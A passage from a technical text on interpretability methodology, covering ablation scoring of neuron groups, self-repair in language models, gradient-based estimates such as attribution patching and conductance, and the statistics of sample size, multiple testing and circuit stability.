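Suppose a neuron determines the answer on 10% of the images of a class, whatever other neurons are present, and has no effect on the rest. Its value for that class is 10 points. An estimate from 25 random images would typically be off by 6 points, since √(0.1 × 0.9 / 25) = 0.06. There is also a 7% chance that none of the 25 images depends on the neuron, in which case its estimated value would be zero in every order.

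The algorithm's confidence intervals can hide this problem. With 25 labelled images, the intervals narrow around the exact value for those 25 images as the algorithm tries more orders. A very narrow interval shows that the algorithm has tried enough orders, but the value could still be badly wrong for other images of the class.

The method is still in use. Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, train a network on one task after another. After each task, they freeze the filters with the highest Shapley values so that later training cannot overwrite them. They compute the values on 10% of each task's data. For CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small pictures that they divided into ten tasks, that was at most 600 labelled images per task.

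Reserving 3% of the filters for each task gave an average accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 59.7% for another method that also reserves part of the network. This suggests a few hundred labelled images can be enough to find useful filters. The comparison was with other training methods and not with simple ablation scores, so it doesn't show that Shapley values were necessary.

### Fitting a regression to random ablations

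Another approach is to ablate many random sets of groups and fit a formula to the results. For each run, let mᵢ be 1 if group i is present and 0 if it is ablated. A linear regression then finds the constant b and the weights wᵢ that best predict performance:

performance ≈ b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ

Every run provides information about all the groups at once. Shah, Ilyas and Madry's component attribution works this way, and Dery and colleagues' Bonsai uses a regression on such runs to decide which parts of a language model to prune.

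The weights depend on how many groups each run removes. Suppose each run keeps each group independently with probability p. With enough runs, the weight of group 1 is the average accuracy with it present minus the average accuracy with it absent. In the two-group example, this difference is 40 × (1 − p) points if either group is enough and 40 × p points if both are needed.

| Share of groups kept | Weight if either is enough | Weight if both are needed |
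|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 4 | 36 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

Keeping half of the groups reproduces the Shapley values here, and keeping nearly all of them gives nearly the same scores as ordinary ablation. Removing different shares of the groups can therefore give very different weights for the same network and labelled examples.

Adding a term for m₁m₂ recovers the interaction, −40 or +40, whatever the share. But with 100 groups, a formula that includes every pair has 5,051 coefficients, and ordinary regression needs at least that many runs to determine them. The runs all use the same labelled set, so adding more does not reduce the error caused by the set's small size.

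### Removing neurons cumulatively

Single ablations show little in a redundant network, so Amjad and colleagues used cumulative ablation. They ranked the neurons, removed more and more of them in that order, and recorded the classification error as they did so. They note that Meyes and colleagues had found that removing a pair of neurons often did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

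In the two-group example, the values on a cumulative curve would be 90, 90, 50 if either group is enough and 90, 50, 50 if both are needed. In a larger network, the curve depends on the ranking, and it measures the damage from removing a whole set without dividing that damage among the set's members.

Amjad and colleagues trained fully connected networks on images of digits, images of clothing and CIFAR-10, repeating each setting 35 or 50 times with different starting weights. They ranked neurons by measures such as mutual information, which is how much information a neuron's output gives about the class. They computed the rankings on validation images and measured the error on separate test images.

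Removing the highest-ranked neurons first shows how many the network must lose before it fails, and removing the lowest-ranked first shows how few it can manage with. Amjad and colleagues found that the fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks was highly redundant. They had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons to destroy classification, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance.

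In the third hidden layer, by contrast, about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 made classification impossible, while removing the other 180, which were inactive rather than backups, had a negligible effect.

Ranking neurons across the whole network at once can be misleading. In the digit networks, removing the neurons with the lowest mutual information did more damage than removing random ones, but most of the lowest-ranked neurons were in the first layer. They detected general features that the second layer needed, so removing them also deprived the more informative neurons of their input. The result therefore may not confirm the finding of Morcos and colleagues that informative neurons matter less.

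When Amjad and colleagues ranked the neurons in each layer separately, removing the most informative ones generally did the most damage. This held for ReLU networks, but the results were less clear for networks with another activation function or with batch normalisation. Information and importance were negatively related across the whole network but positively related within layers, an example of Simpson's paradox.

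### Self-repair in language models

In the examples so far, a backup group does the same thing before and after the ablation. In language models, ablating one component often causes others to change their output in a way that partly compensates for the missing one. This self-repair happens within a single forward pass.

Researchers detect this compensation by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. A transformer keeps a running total of its components' outputs and uses it to compute a logit, or raw output, for every possible next word. A component's direct effect is how much its own output contributes to the correct word's logit through this total, excluding its influence on later components. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when a researcher ablates the component and lets all later components respond. If later components did not compensate, the total effect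 should be at least as large as the direct effect, because the ablation might also disrupt them.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that later layers often partly compensate for an ablated one. They gave a version of Chinchilla with 7 billion weights prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For most layers and most prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, layer 20 contributed more than before, and some later blocks of neurons lowered the logit of the model's preferred answer less than before.

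The compensation was only partial on average. Dropout cannot explain it, because the training of this model did not use any.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. In a test on a million tokens (words or parts of words), many heads in Pythia-1B showed self-repair, and it occurred in other models too. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head. A score from a few dozen examples could therefore depend heavily on how much repair happened on those examples.

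Some of this repair, possibly 30%, involves no backup component. Before computing the logits, the model divides its running total by a scaling factor S that reflects the total's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the factor falls to S′ and everything else in the total counts for more:

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 10 and the head's direct effect is 0.5. If the ablation removes the direct effect and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the 2% change in scale offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 direct effect.

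This final scaling affects the logits and the loss, but it can change which word comes first only if constants are added afterwards. The scaling also depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The scaling amplified the other contributions on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

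### Repair may weaken in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of the damage other components repair in six Pythia models of different sizes. They used the task of naming the recipient of a gift and measured the margin between the correct name and the other person's name. They removed the heads that retrieve the correct name, then accounted for the loss with

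output harm = D − R − B − N

Here D is the direct contribution of the removed heads. R is the change in certain heads that normally suppress the model's favoured answer, B is the change in all other components, and N is the effect of the final scaling. A positive R, B or N offsets part of the loss.

When ablation removed a contribution of 0.5 logits, the smallest model, with 410 million weights, compensated by about 0.55 logits, so its margin ended slightly higher than before. The largest model, with 12 billion weights, kept about 0.38 of the loss.

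Gupta and colleagues then removed somewhat larger contributions and tested the effect of holding other heads at their intact outputs, so that those heads could not respond. The table gives the results in logits for four of the models.

| Model | Removed contribution | Harm with normal responses | Harm with backup heads held fixed | Harm with backup and suppressing heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
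| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the two smallest models, removing heads that directly supported the right answer increased its margin. An ablation score based on the margin would be negative for these heads, even though they contribute much of the support for that answer. The low score is mainly due to the suppressing heads, since when those are held fixed as well, the margin falls by about as much as the removed heads contributed.

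Holding the 12B model's backup heads fixed added 0.30 logits of harm, so these heads were still useful. Yet the direct contributions of all responding heads rose by only 0.07 in total. Gupta and colleagues suggest that changes in many heads may partly cancel out, but they did not test this.

So the same score can reflect different amounts of underlying damage in a small model and a large one. The evidence for a trend with model size comes from only one task, built from 30 sentence templates. Gupta and colleagues' error ranges cover variation between prompts but not between separately trained models of the same size.

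### Repair as the release of opposition

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair has a single mechanism, in which the components that seem to compensate were already working against the ablated component in the intact model, so removing its signal leaves them with less to oppose. Rushing and Nanda thought that self-repair was too irregular to have a single mechanism.

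Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models that judged statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They changed the signal from these core neurons in steps and measured how the contributions of other components changed.

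They expressed each step as a dose λ, which is 1 for a core neuron's normal activation, 0 for the midpoint between its activations on the two statements, and −1 for its activation on the partner statement. If the other components switched on only after a loss, their contributions would stay flat at first and then rise. Instead, they mostly followed a straight line,

contribution = own part + γ × λ

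Of 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, so they supported the verdict more, or opposed it less, as the core's signal weakened. Lines fitted to the components' contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

This is good evidence for steady opposition in the components that Ahmad and colleagues examined. But they selected candidates whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, and they studied one task at one position in the text. The share of components with a negative slope could be quite different for other components, tasks or positions.

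The dose scale also shows how the replacement value can change the amount of repair. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Replacing both activations with their midpoint, 2, removes the difference between the statements. Replacing them with zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, well beyond the value for the false one, and a dose of +2 on the false statement, which doubles the neuron's normal signal. Opposing components would respond in opposite directions on the two statements, and the zero-ablation score would average both responses.

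If two core neurons share a signal, ablating only one can also understate how strongly other components respond to that signal. In the models with two core neurons, disturbing both moved the opposing components more than disturbing either one alone. At low doses, the joint effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects, because when Ahmad and colleagues disturbed only one core neuron, the other kept part of the signal going.

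## Estimating the scores with gradients

Running every ablation takes a lot of compute, because G groups and n labelled examples require G × n forward passes. Scoring connections between components takes even more, because there are more connections than components. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, state that exact scores require two forward passes per connection per example, and they had enough compute to calculate them only for GPT-2 small.

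Using gradients avoids most of this computation. The gradient ∂L/∂aᵢ is the rate at which the loss L changes as the activation aᵢ changes. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train the network, computes this rate for every neuron in a single backward pass. Each example therefore needs one forward pass and one backward pass, however many groups there are.

### The first-order estimate

Ablation moves each activation in the group from aᵢ to its replacement rᵢ. If the loss followed a straight line, its change would be the distance moved times the slope, added up over the neurons. In a real network this is an approximation:

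L(ablated) − L(intact) ≈ Σ (rᵢ − aᵢ) · ∂L/∂aᵢ

The sum runs over the neurons i in the group, and over all positions in the image if the network is convolutional. The gradients come from the intact network, and the estimate for a labelled set is the average over its examples. A positive value means the loss rises when the group is ablated. Researchers who look for circuits call this attribution patching when the replacement comes from another input.

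Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2, a replacement value of 0.5 and a gradient of −0.1. Its estimate is (0.5 − 2) × (−0.1) = 0.15. If the other neuron in its group has an estimate of 0.05, the group's estimate is 0.20. We can reuse these estimates for every other group that contains these neurons, so scoring random control groups requires only some extra addition.

The estimate requires a measure with a useful slope. Accuracy doesn't have one, because a tiny change in an activation almost never changes an answer, so loss or margin must be used instead. Ghorbani and Zou count this restriction as a drawback of gradient methods, since Shapley values work with any measure of performance. KL divergence from the intact network's outputs is also unsuitable, because it is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its slope there is zero for every neuron.

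The estimate also scores a group as the sum of its neurons' scores, so the estimated interaction between any two groups is always zero. *OrthoReg* (2020) objects to the same assumption in pruning methods, which add up the importance of filters as if they were independent, even though filters in the same layer are often highly correlated.

Even for a single neuron, the average can be badly wrong. One example is the classifier from the discussion of replacement values, which picks class A when 2a₁ + a₂ − 6 is above zero. We treat that expression as the output for A minus the output for B. The table shows what happens when we set a₁, which is always 3, to zero.

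| | Change in margin | Estimated change in loss | Real change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A examples | −6 | +1.61 | +4.69 |
| Class B examples | +6 | −1.61 | −0.31 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | +2.19 |

The estimated changes in margin would be exact here because the expression is linear. But the estimated changes in loss cancel out, even though the average loss actually rises by 2.19.

### When the gradient is zero but the group matters

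Now take two neurons that contribute to performance through

f = min(a₁ + a₂, 1)

with both activations at 1. Their sum is 2, well above the cap, so a small change in either has no effect and both gradients are zero. The first-order estimate for the pair is therefore 0. Yet setting both to zero lowers f from 1 to 0. Setting only one of them to zero changes nothing, so the estimate is right for each neuron alone and wrong for the pair. This is the redundant case, in which either neuron is enough.

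The slope at the starting point gives no information about the slope along the rest of the path. A better estimate averages the slope along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). At a point (t, t) on this path, the sum is 2t. Each gradient is 1 while t is below ½ and 0 above that, so each averages ½. Multiplying this average by the change in each neuron's value, which is 1, gives each neuron a score of ½, and the two scores add up to the whole fall of 1.

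Averaging also corrects estimates that are too large. If f = max(a − 1, 0) and a is 1.5, then f is 0.5 and its slope is 1. The first-order estimate of the drop in f when a is set to zero is 1.5, three times the actual drop. The slope is 1 along only the last third of the path from 0 to 1.5 and 0 along the rest, so the average slope is ⅓, which gives the correct drop of ⅓ × 1.5 = 0.5.

### Integrated gradients and conductance

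This averaging is called integrated gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in 2017 to show how much each part of an input, such as a pixel, contributes to a prediction. For an input x and a baseline x′, such as a black image, the score of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dt

where F is the network's output and the gradient is taken at the point x′ + t(x − x′). The scores of all the features add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property known as completeness.

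The same formula works for hidden neurons, with activations in place of pixels. If the path moves only the neurons in one group and leaves the others at their intact values, then by completeness the group's attributions sum to its exact ablation effect. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) used this to predict the effects of mean ablation one component at a time, with 32 steps along each path. But direct ablation gives the same answer with one forward pass, so this method saves no computation.

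The saving comes only when all the neurons in a layer share a path. Completeness then fixes the total for the layer, but a group's share of that total can differ from its ablation score. In the min example, the shared path gives a₁ a score of ½, although ablating a₁ alone does no damage.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, defined conductance by moving the input instead of the activations. As the input changes gradually from the baseline to the actual image, each hidden neuron's activation changes with it. The conductance of neuron y is

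Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (dy/dt) dt

To calculate a neuron's conductance, we multiply each small change in its activation by the gradient at that point and add up the products. A group's conductance is the sum of its neurons' conductances. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that conductance is the same as integrated gradients on the hidden layer, except that it uses the activations' actual path, which is usually curved.

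Some methods mix the two. They average the gradient as the input moves along a path, then multiply the average by the total change in activation. Suppose a neuron's activation rises steadily from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and then stays at 1. The output is the square of the activation, so it also rises by 1. The gradient averages 1 in the first half and is 2 in the second, so the mixed method gives 1.5. Conductance gives 1, because it counts the gradient only while the activation is changing.

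*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026), which uses conductance to look for circuits, proves a general version of this. If the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance ranks the branches in the same order as the size of their ablation effects, but the mixed method may not. The proof does not cover networks whose later layers combine neurons the way the min function does.

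Conductance also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, conductance measures how much a neuron contributes to the difference between the network's outputs on the photograph and on the black image. That may be quite different from the damage done by replacing the neuron's activation with its mean.

The simpler estimate, gradient times activation, sometimes does better in practice. Dhamdhere and colleagues ablated filters one at a time in an ImageNet classifier, using 100 images and the ten top-ranked filters for each image. The correlation with the fall in the predicted class's output was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activation alone. They point out that ablating one filter at a time is almost the same as measuring a gradient, so this test favours the gradient. When they removed filters in order of conductance, the prediction changed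 after an average of 3.7 removals.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested larger groups in a network for handwritten digits. They took the 10% of a layer's neurons whose activations differed most from their values on a black image, and set them to those values. They then compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores. Conductance was no more accurate than the gradient times the difference in activation. DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences in activation back through the network by fixed rules, had an error about 8% lower in the first convolutional layer and 43% lower in the second. DeepLIFT took about 15 seconds, while conductance with ten steps took more than nine minutes. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against assuming that the plain gradient will do as well elsewhere, because it fails when neurons saturate, as in the min example.

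### What the pruning studies found

Most of the early comparisons with real ablation come from pruning. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) scored each filter by its activation times its gradient. Apart from its sign, this product is the first-order estimate of the effect of replacing the activation with zero. In a trained network it tends to average to about zero, as it did for a₁, so they took its absolute value on each example before averaging. This hides whether a filter helps or harms.

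They compared these scores with the absolute change in loss from removing each filter in turn, in two network designs trained on birds, flowers or ImageNet. The rank correlations were between 0.58 and 0.81 within layers, but between 0.02 and 0.37 across all layers, because the scale of the scores differed between layers. Rescaling the scores in each layer raised the correlations across all layers to between 0.55 and 0.78. Comparing groups only within a layer also avoids the difference in scale.

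In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) improved the method by multiplying each neuron's output by a "gate" fixed at 1 and squaring the gradient with respect to the gate. They compared the resulting scores with real ablation of single filters, using a few thousand ImageNet images. The table gives the rank correlations across all layers.

| Network | 2016 method | 2019 method | Size of the weights |
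|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.287 | 0.965 | 0.587 |
| VGG11 | 0.968 | 0.999 | 0.812 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.472 | 0.932 | 0.300 |

In a smaller ResNet, moving the gate from after batch normalisation to before it lowered the correlation from 0.955 to 0.275 for the first convolution in each block. A likely reason is that batch normalisation scales a slightly weakened signal back up, which makes the gradient small, but cannot restore a signal that has been removed completely.

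High correlations for single filters do not imply high correlations for groups. The 2019 study found that summing signed contributions over a large set of weights and then squaring the total gave very low correlations with real importance, so its default was to square each weight's contribution before summing. It also found that a filter's importance changes as other filters are removed. Removing 10,000 neurons in one step and then retraining gave an error 0.68 percentage points higher than removing them 100 at a time and recomputing the scores each round.

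*LLM-Pruner* (Ma, Fang and Wang, 2023) used gradients to score groups of weights in language models, with a calibration set of only ten short text samples. Each group consisted of weights that have to be removed together, because deleting one leaves the others without an input or output. It scored each weight by its value times its gradient and combined the scores within each group.

Removing about 20% of LLaMA-7B's weights in this way, without retraining, lowered average accuracy on seven tests from 63.3% to 56.7%. Removing random groups lowered it to 52.7%, so the scores helped, but the model kept much of its accuracy even without them. In ChatGLM-6B, the same kind of score did much worse than random selection. Using it to remove 10% of the weights lowered accuracy from 47.1% to 36.5%, while random removal lowered it to 45.2%. Adding up the signed products within each weight matrix before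 taking the absolute value gave an accuracy of 46.2%.

The rule for combining scores within a group also affected the results. Taking the largest score gave the best predictions of ordinary text. Using only the score of the last part of the group gave the worst text predictions but the best classification results. *Sample-aware Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025) searched for the best combination of calibration samples and scoring formula, and improved on LLM-Pruner's average performance by 1.37%.

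### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies show that the accuracy of the first-order estimate varies greatly between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the estimate with the effect of actually replacing activations in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. A researcher could not have detected the failure in π0.5 from the gradients alone.

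*Polymorphism Is Rotation* tried the first-order estimate before turning to integrated gradients. In three of five training runs, the estimates were negatively correlated with the measured effects of mean ablation, and the highest correlation in any run was only 0.585. The paper's explanation is that gradients are small near the end of training, so noise dominates them. Méloux and colleagues found that gradient scores also vary more from input to input than exact scores do.

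Attention heads can saturate too. A head distributes its attention over the words of a text, and when nearly all of it goes to one word, a small change has almost no effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that gradient estimates miss such heads, and that researchers still list whether the first-order approximation is adequate as an open problem.

One remedy is to include curvature. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error into a quadratic term, which is usually larger, and a remainder. Computing the quadratic term takes one extra calculation with second derivatives, but not the full table of them. This correction would not help in the min example, where f is constant near (1, 1) and its second derivatives are therefore also zero.

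Another remedy is to measure a few effects exactly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the estimation error, and that a component's error on one set of prompts predicted its error on others well. A few real interventions can therefore show where the gradients are unreliable.

### Using gradients to make a shortlist

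With a small labelled dataset, estimating the scores may be unnecessary. Scoring 100 groups on 200 images takes 20,000 forward passes, which is quick for a small classifier. Gradients become useful when there are many groups or the model is slow. In those cases, it is safest to use them to shortlist groups, then score the shortlist by actually ablating each group.

Suppose there are 500 groups, each with its own 19 random controls, and 200 labelled images. Ablating every group and control on every image takes 500 × 20 × 200 = 2 million forward passes. If gradients reduce the candidates to 25 groups, ablating these and their controls takes 100,000.

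A researcher can shortlist groups without using any labels, by computing gradients of the difference between the network's two highest class outputs on thousands of unlabelled images. Keeping the labelled images for ablation also ensures that the groups are chosen and scored on different examples.

Ablating the shortlisted groups will show which ones the gradients overrated, but it will miss important groups that aren't on the shortlist. Adding the top groups by integrated gradients or conductance should catch some of the saturated ones. The researcher can also ablate 25 randomly chosen groups from outside the shortlist, which takes another 5,000 passes, not counting controls. If several of these do as much damage when ablated as the shortlisted groups, the gradients estimate the scores poorly for that network and the shortlist needs to be longer.

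## How many labelled examples a score needs

Ablating the shortlisted groups removes the error of the gradient estimates, but the scores still depend on which labelled examples happen to be in the set. For accuracy, we can calculate how large this error is likely to be. Suppose that, out of n examples, ablation turns b right answers into wrong ones and c wrong answers into right ones. Then

score = (b − c) / n

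standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If the examples are a random sample from the population, the standard error is the typical distance between the score and the population score. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score and contains the population score for about 95% of such samples.

If 200 examples give b = 14 and c = 6, the score is 4 percentage points with a standard error of 2.2, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 8.3. The exact McNemar test, which is safer when few answers change, treats each of the 20 changed answers as a fair coin toss. A split of 14 to 6, or a more uneven one, would occur about 12% of the time (p ≈ 0.12). The group could therefore matter a good deal or not at all. With 2,000 examples and the same rates (b = 140, c = 60), the interval narrows to between 2.6 and 5.4.

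Using the same examples for both networks makes the score more precise. Suppose the intact network gets 92% right and the ablated one 88%. If a researcher measured these accuracies on two separate sets of 200 examples, the standard error of the difference would be 3.0 points instead of 2.2, and each set would need about 1.8 times as many examples to bring it back down to 2.2. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons for language models in general, because they add precision without requiring more examples. The same count also works for comparing a group with one of its random control groups, using the examples that only one of the two ablated networks gets right.

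For loss or margin, the standard error of a score is the standard deviation of the per-example changes divided by √n. In the earlier comparison of groups A and B, the standard error of the loss score is 0 for A, because ablating it affected every image equally, and 0.21 for B, whose score came from only two images.

All these formulas assume that the examples are independent. Suppose the 200 images came from 20 patients, ten from each, and the answers for a patient's images always changed together. There would then be only 20 independent observations, and the standard error would be about 7 points at the same rates of change.

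### Planning the size of the labelled set

A researcher can estimate in advance how many examples it will take to detect a drop of a given size. The usual target is 80% power, which means that the 95% interval would exclude zero in 80% of samples. The number needed is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × (r − d²) / d²

where d is the drop in accuracy and r is the share of examples whose answers switch between right and wrong. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and 0.84 from the 80% power. The flip rate on unlabelled examples gives an upper limit for r.

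| Drop to detect | 5% of answers switch | 10% switch | 20% switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | Impossible | 70 | 150 |
| 4 points | 240 | 480 | 970 |
| 2 points | 970 | 1,950 | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 15,700 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many examples. The number needed also grows with the share of answers that switch between right and wrong. Detecting the 1-point drop takes about 7,800 examples when 10% of answers switch, but only about 780 when 1% switch, all from right to wrong.

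These numbers are easy to underestimate. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a common shortcut, in which researchers take the sample size for one of the two accuracies and reduce it to allow for the correlation between them. The result is half of what it should be, because a difference contains the errors of both accuracies. In the paper's worked example, the correct number was about 1,028. For the 4-point drop above, the shortcut would give about 240 examples instead of 480. The mistake lies in applying standard statistical tools, which are themselves correct, to the wrong problem.

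*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) does a similar calculation for comparing two language models and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions. If 10% of answers switch, 1,000 examples are enough to detect a drop of about 2.8 points, and 200 are enough to detect a drop of about 6.

Significant scores from small samples also tend to exaggerate the real effect. If the real drop is 4 points and 10% of answers switch, the 95% interval excludes zero in only about 44% of samples of 200 examples. With 20 changed answers, the exact test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if at least 15 change in the same direction, which means a score of at least 5 points. A researcher who reports only the significant scores will therefore mostly report overestimates.

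A score based on the margin can need far fewer examples than one based on accuracy, because every example contributes to it. If ablation lowers the margin by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, about 31 examples give 80% power to detect the change. But a change in the margin may not lower accuracy.

### Class scores and groups that change no answers

With 20 examples per class, one changed answer moves a class score by 5 points. The smallest loss that brings p below 0.05 in the exact test is six changed answers, all for the worse, since six tosses of a fair coin all land the same way 3.1% of the time and five tosses 6.3%. Six errors are a drop of 30 points on a class with 20 examples and 12 points on an ImageNet class with 50 validation images. A smaller loss on a single class could easily be chance, even before allowing for the number of classes.

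If ablating a group changes no answers in the sample, b and c are both zero and the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is far too small. If ablation changed 1.5% of answers in the population, a sample of 200 would contain no changed answers about 5% of the time, because 0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Zero changes in 200 examples therefore rule out only rates above about 1.5%, and the population score could still be as high as 1.5 points. Dividing 3 by the number of examples gives the approximate limit on the rate.

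Unlabelled examples can lower the limit considerably. If ablation leaves the top class the same on all of 10,000 unlabelled images, it probably changes fewer than 0.03% of answers.

### The highest of many scores is too high

Researchers usually score more than one group. Suppose 100 groups have no effect on accuracy in the population, and each score has a standard error of 2.2 points. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 100 scores would average about 5.6 points. A researcher who did not know that this score was the highest of 100 would take it as strong evidence that the group matters.

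In practice the errors are correlated, because predictions for images close to a class boundary tend to change under many ablations. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of groups, the highest score would average about 3.9 points, which is still large for groups that have no effect.

The same bias affects groups that do matter. Suppose the population scores of 100 groups vary around an average of 2 points with a standard deviation of 2.2, and the scores have independent standard errors of 2.2. The highest score will average about 9.8 points. On a fresh set of examples, the same group will average about 5.9, because on average half of its lead over the average group was luck.

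Significance tests also need an adjustment for the number of groups tested. At the usual threshold of 0.05, up to 5 of 100 groups without any effect will pass on average. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but few groups can pass. With 100 groups, p must be below 0.0005. A group with 20 changed answers reaches that only if at least 18 of them changed in the same direction, which is a score of at least 8 percentage points on 200 examples.

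Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict, because it limits only the expected share of false results among the groups that pass. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 100 groups and a limit of 10%, it finds the largest position k at which the p-value is no higher than 0.10 × k/100, and accepts the first k groups.

Suppose each of the 100 groups has 20 changed answers. Three groups split 18 to 2 (p = 0.0004), two split 17 to 3 (p = 0.0026), one splits 16 to 4 (p = 0.0118), and the rest are closer to even. The fifth p-value, 0.0026, is below its limit of 0.005, so the procedure accepts the first five groups. The sixth, 0.0118, is above its limit of 0.006. Bonferroni would accept only three. The 10% guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation, and a stricter version of the procedure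 covers any correlation.

The number of controls also limits tests against random control groups. With 19 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, so no group can pass a correction for 100 tests. Reaching the corrected threshold of 0.0005 takes 1,999 controls for each group, which requires a lot of computing but no more labels.

### Choosing groups on some examples and scoring them on others

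A correction for multiple tests controls false positives, but it doesn't fix the inflated scores. To get unbiased scores, a researcher can choose the groups using one part of the labelled set and score them on the rest. The second part had no influence on the choice, so luck in the first part doesn't inflate the scores.

Splitting 200 examples into halves raises the standard error of the final score from 2.2 to 3.1 points. It can also make significance harder to reach. Suppose the researcher takes the top five groups from the first half and tests them on the second, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/5 = 0.01. If ten of the 100 answers change, all ten must change for the worse to reach significance, which means a score of 10 points. Testing all 100 groups on all 200 examples required only 8 points. Splitting is worthwhile if the size of the effect matters. If the question is only which groups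 have an effect, testing every group on all the examples and correcting for the number of tests may find more of them. Choosing the groups without labels avoids this trade-off.

### Bootstrapping the ranking

The bootstrap shows how reliable the ranking of groups is, which standard errors for single groups don't. The researcher draws 200 examples with replacement from the original 200, so some appear several times and others not at all, then recalculates every group's score on this new set and ranks the groups again. The whole procedure is repeated a thousand times or more. The network doesn't have to run again if the researcher has stored whether each ablation improved each answer, worsened it or did neither.

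All the groups should be scored on the same bootstrap draws, to preserve the correlations between their scores. The draws then show how often each group ranks in, say, the top ten. If two groups score 4 and 2 points, with independent errors and a standard error of 2.2 each, their order will be reversed in about 26% of the draws.

The bootstrap can only reuse the labelled examples, so a group whose ablation changed no answers will score zero in every draw, even though its population score could be as high as 1.5 points. The group with the highest score also keeps any advantage it got from luck, because the draws vary around the original scores.

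### How much circuits change between samples

Méloux and colleagues studied this kind of instability in language models, using circuits instead of neuron groups. They scored the connections between a model's components, called edges, averaged the scores over a set of prompts and kept the most important edges as the circuit. They then changed the prompts, found a new circuit and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

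They first scored single edges in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often close to half the mean when they calculated the scores exactly, and often exceeded the mean when they estimated them with gradients.

Averaging can deal with variation of this size. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of a tenth of the mean. The accuracy score with b = 14 and c = 6 is much noisier, since its standard deviation across images is nearly eight times its mean. Even after averaging, small errors can change which edges are included in a circuit, because GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and many may have scores close to the cut-off.

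Méloux and colleagues tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: naming the recipient of a gift, continuing a range of years with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject. They changed the prompts by bootstrapping the original dataset 100 times, generating new datasets, or paraphrasing. The average Jaccard index was 0.56 for the bootstrap, 0.79 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

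| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, years | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
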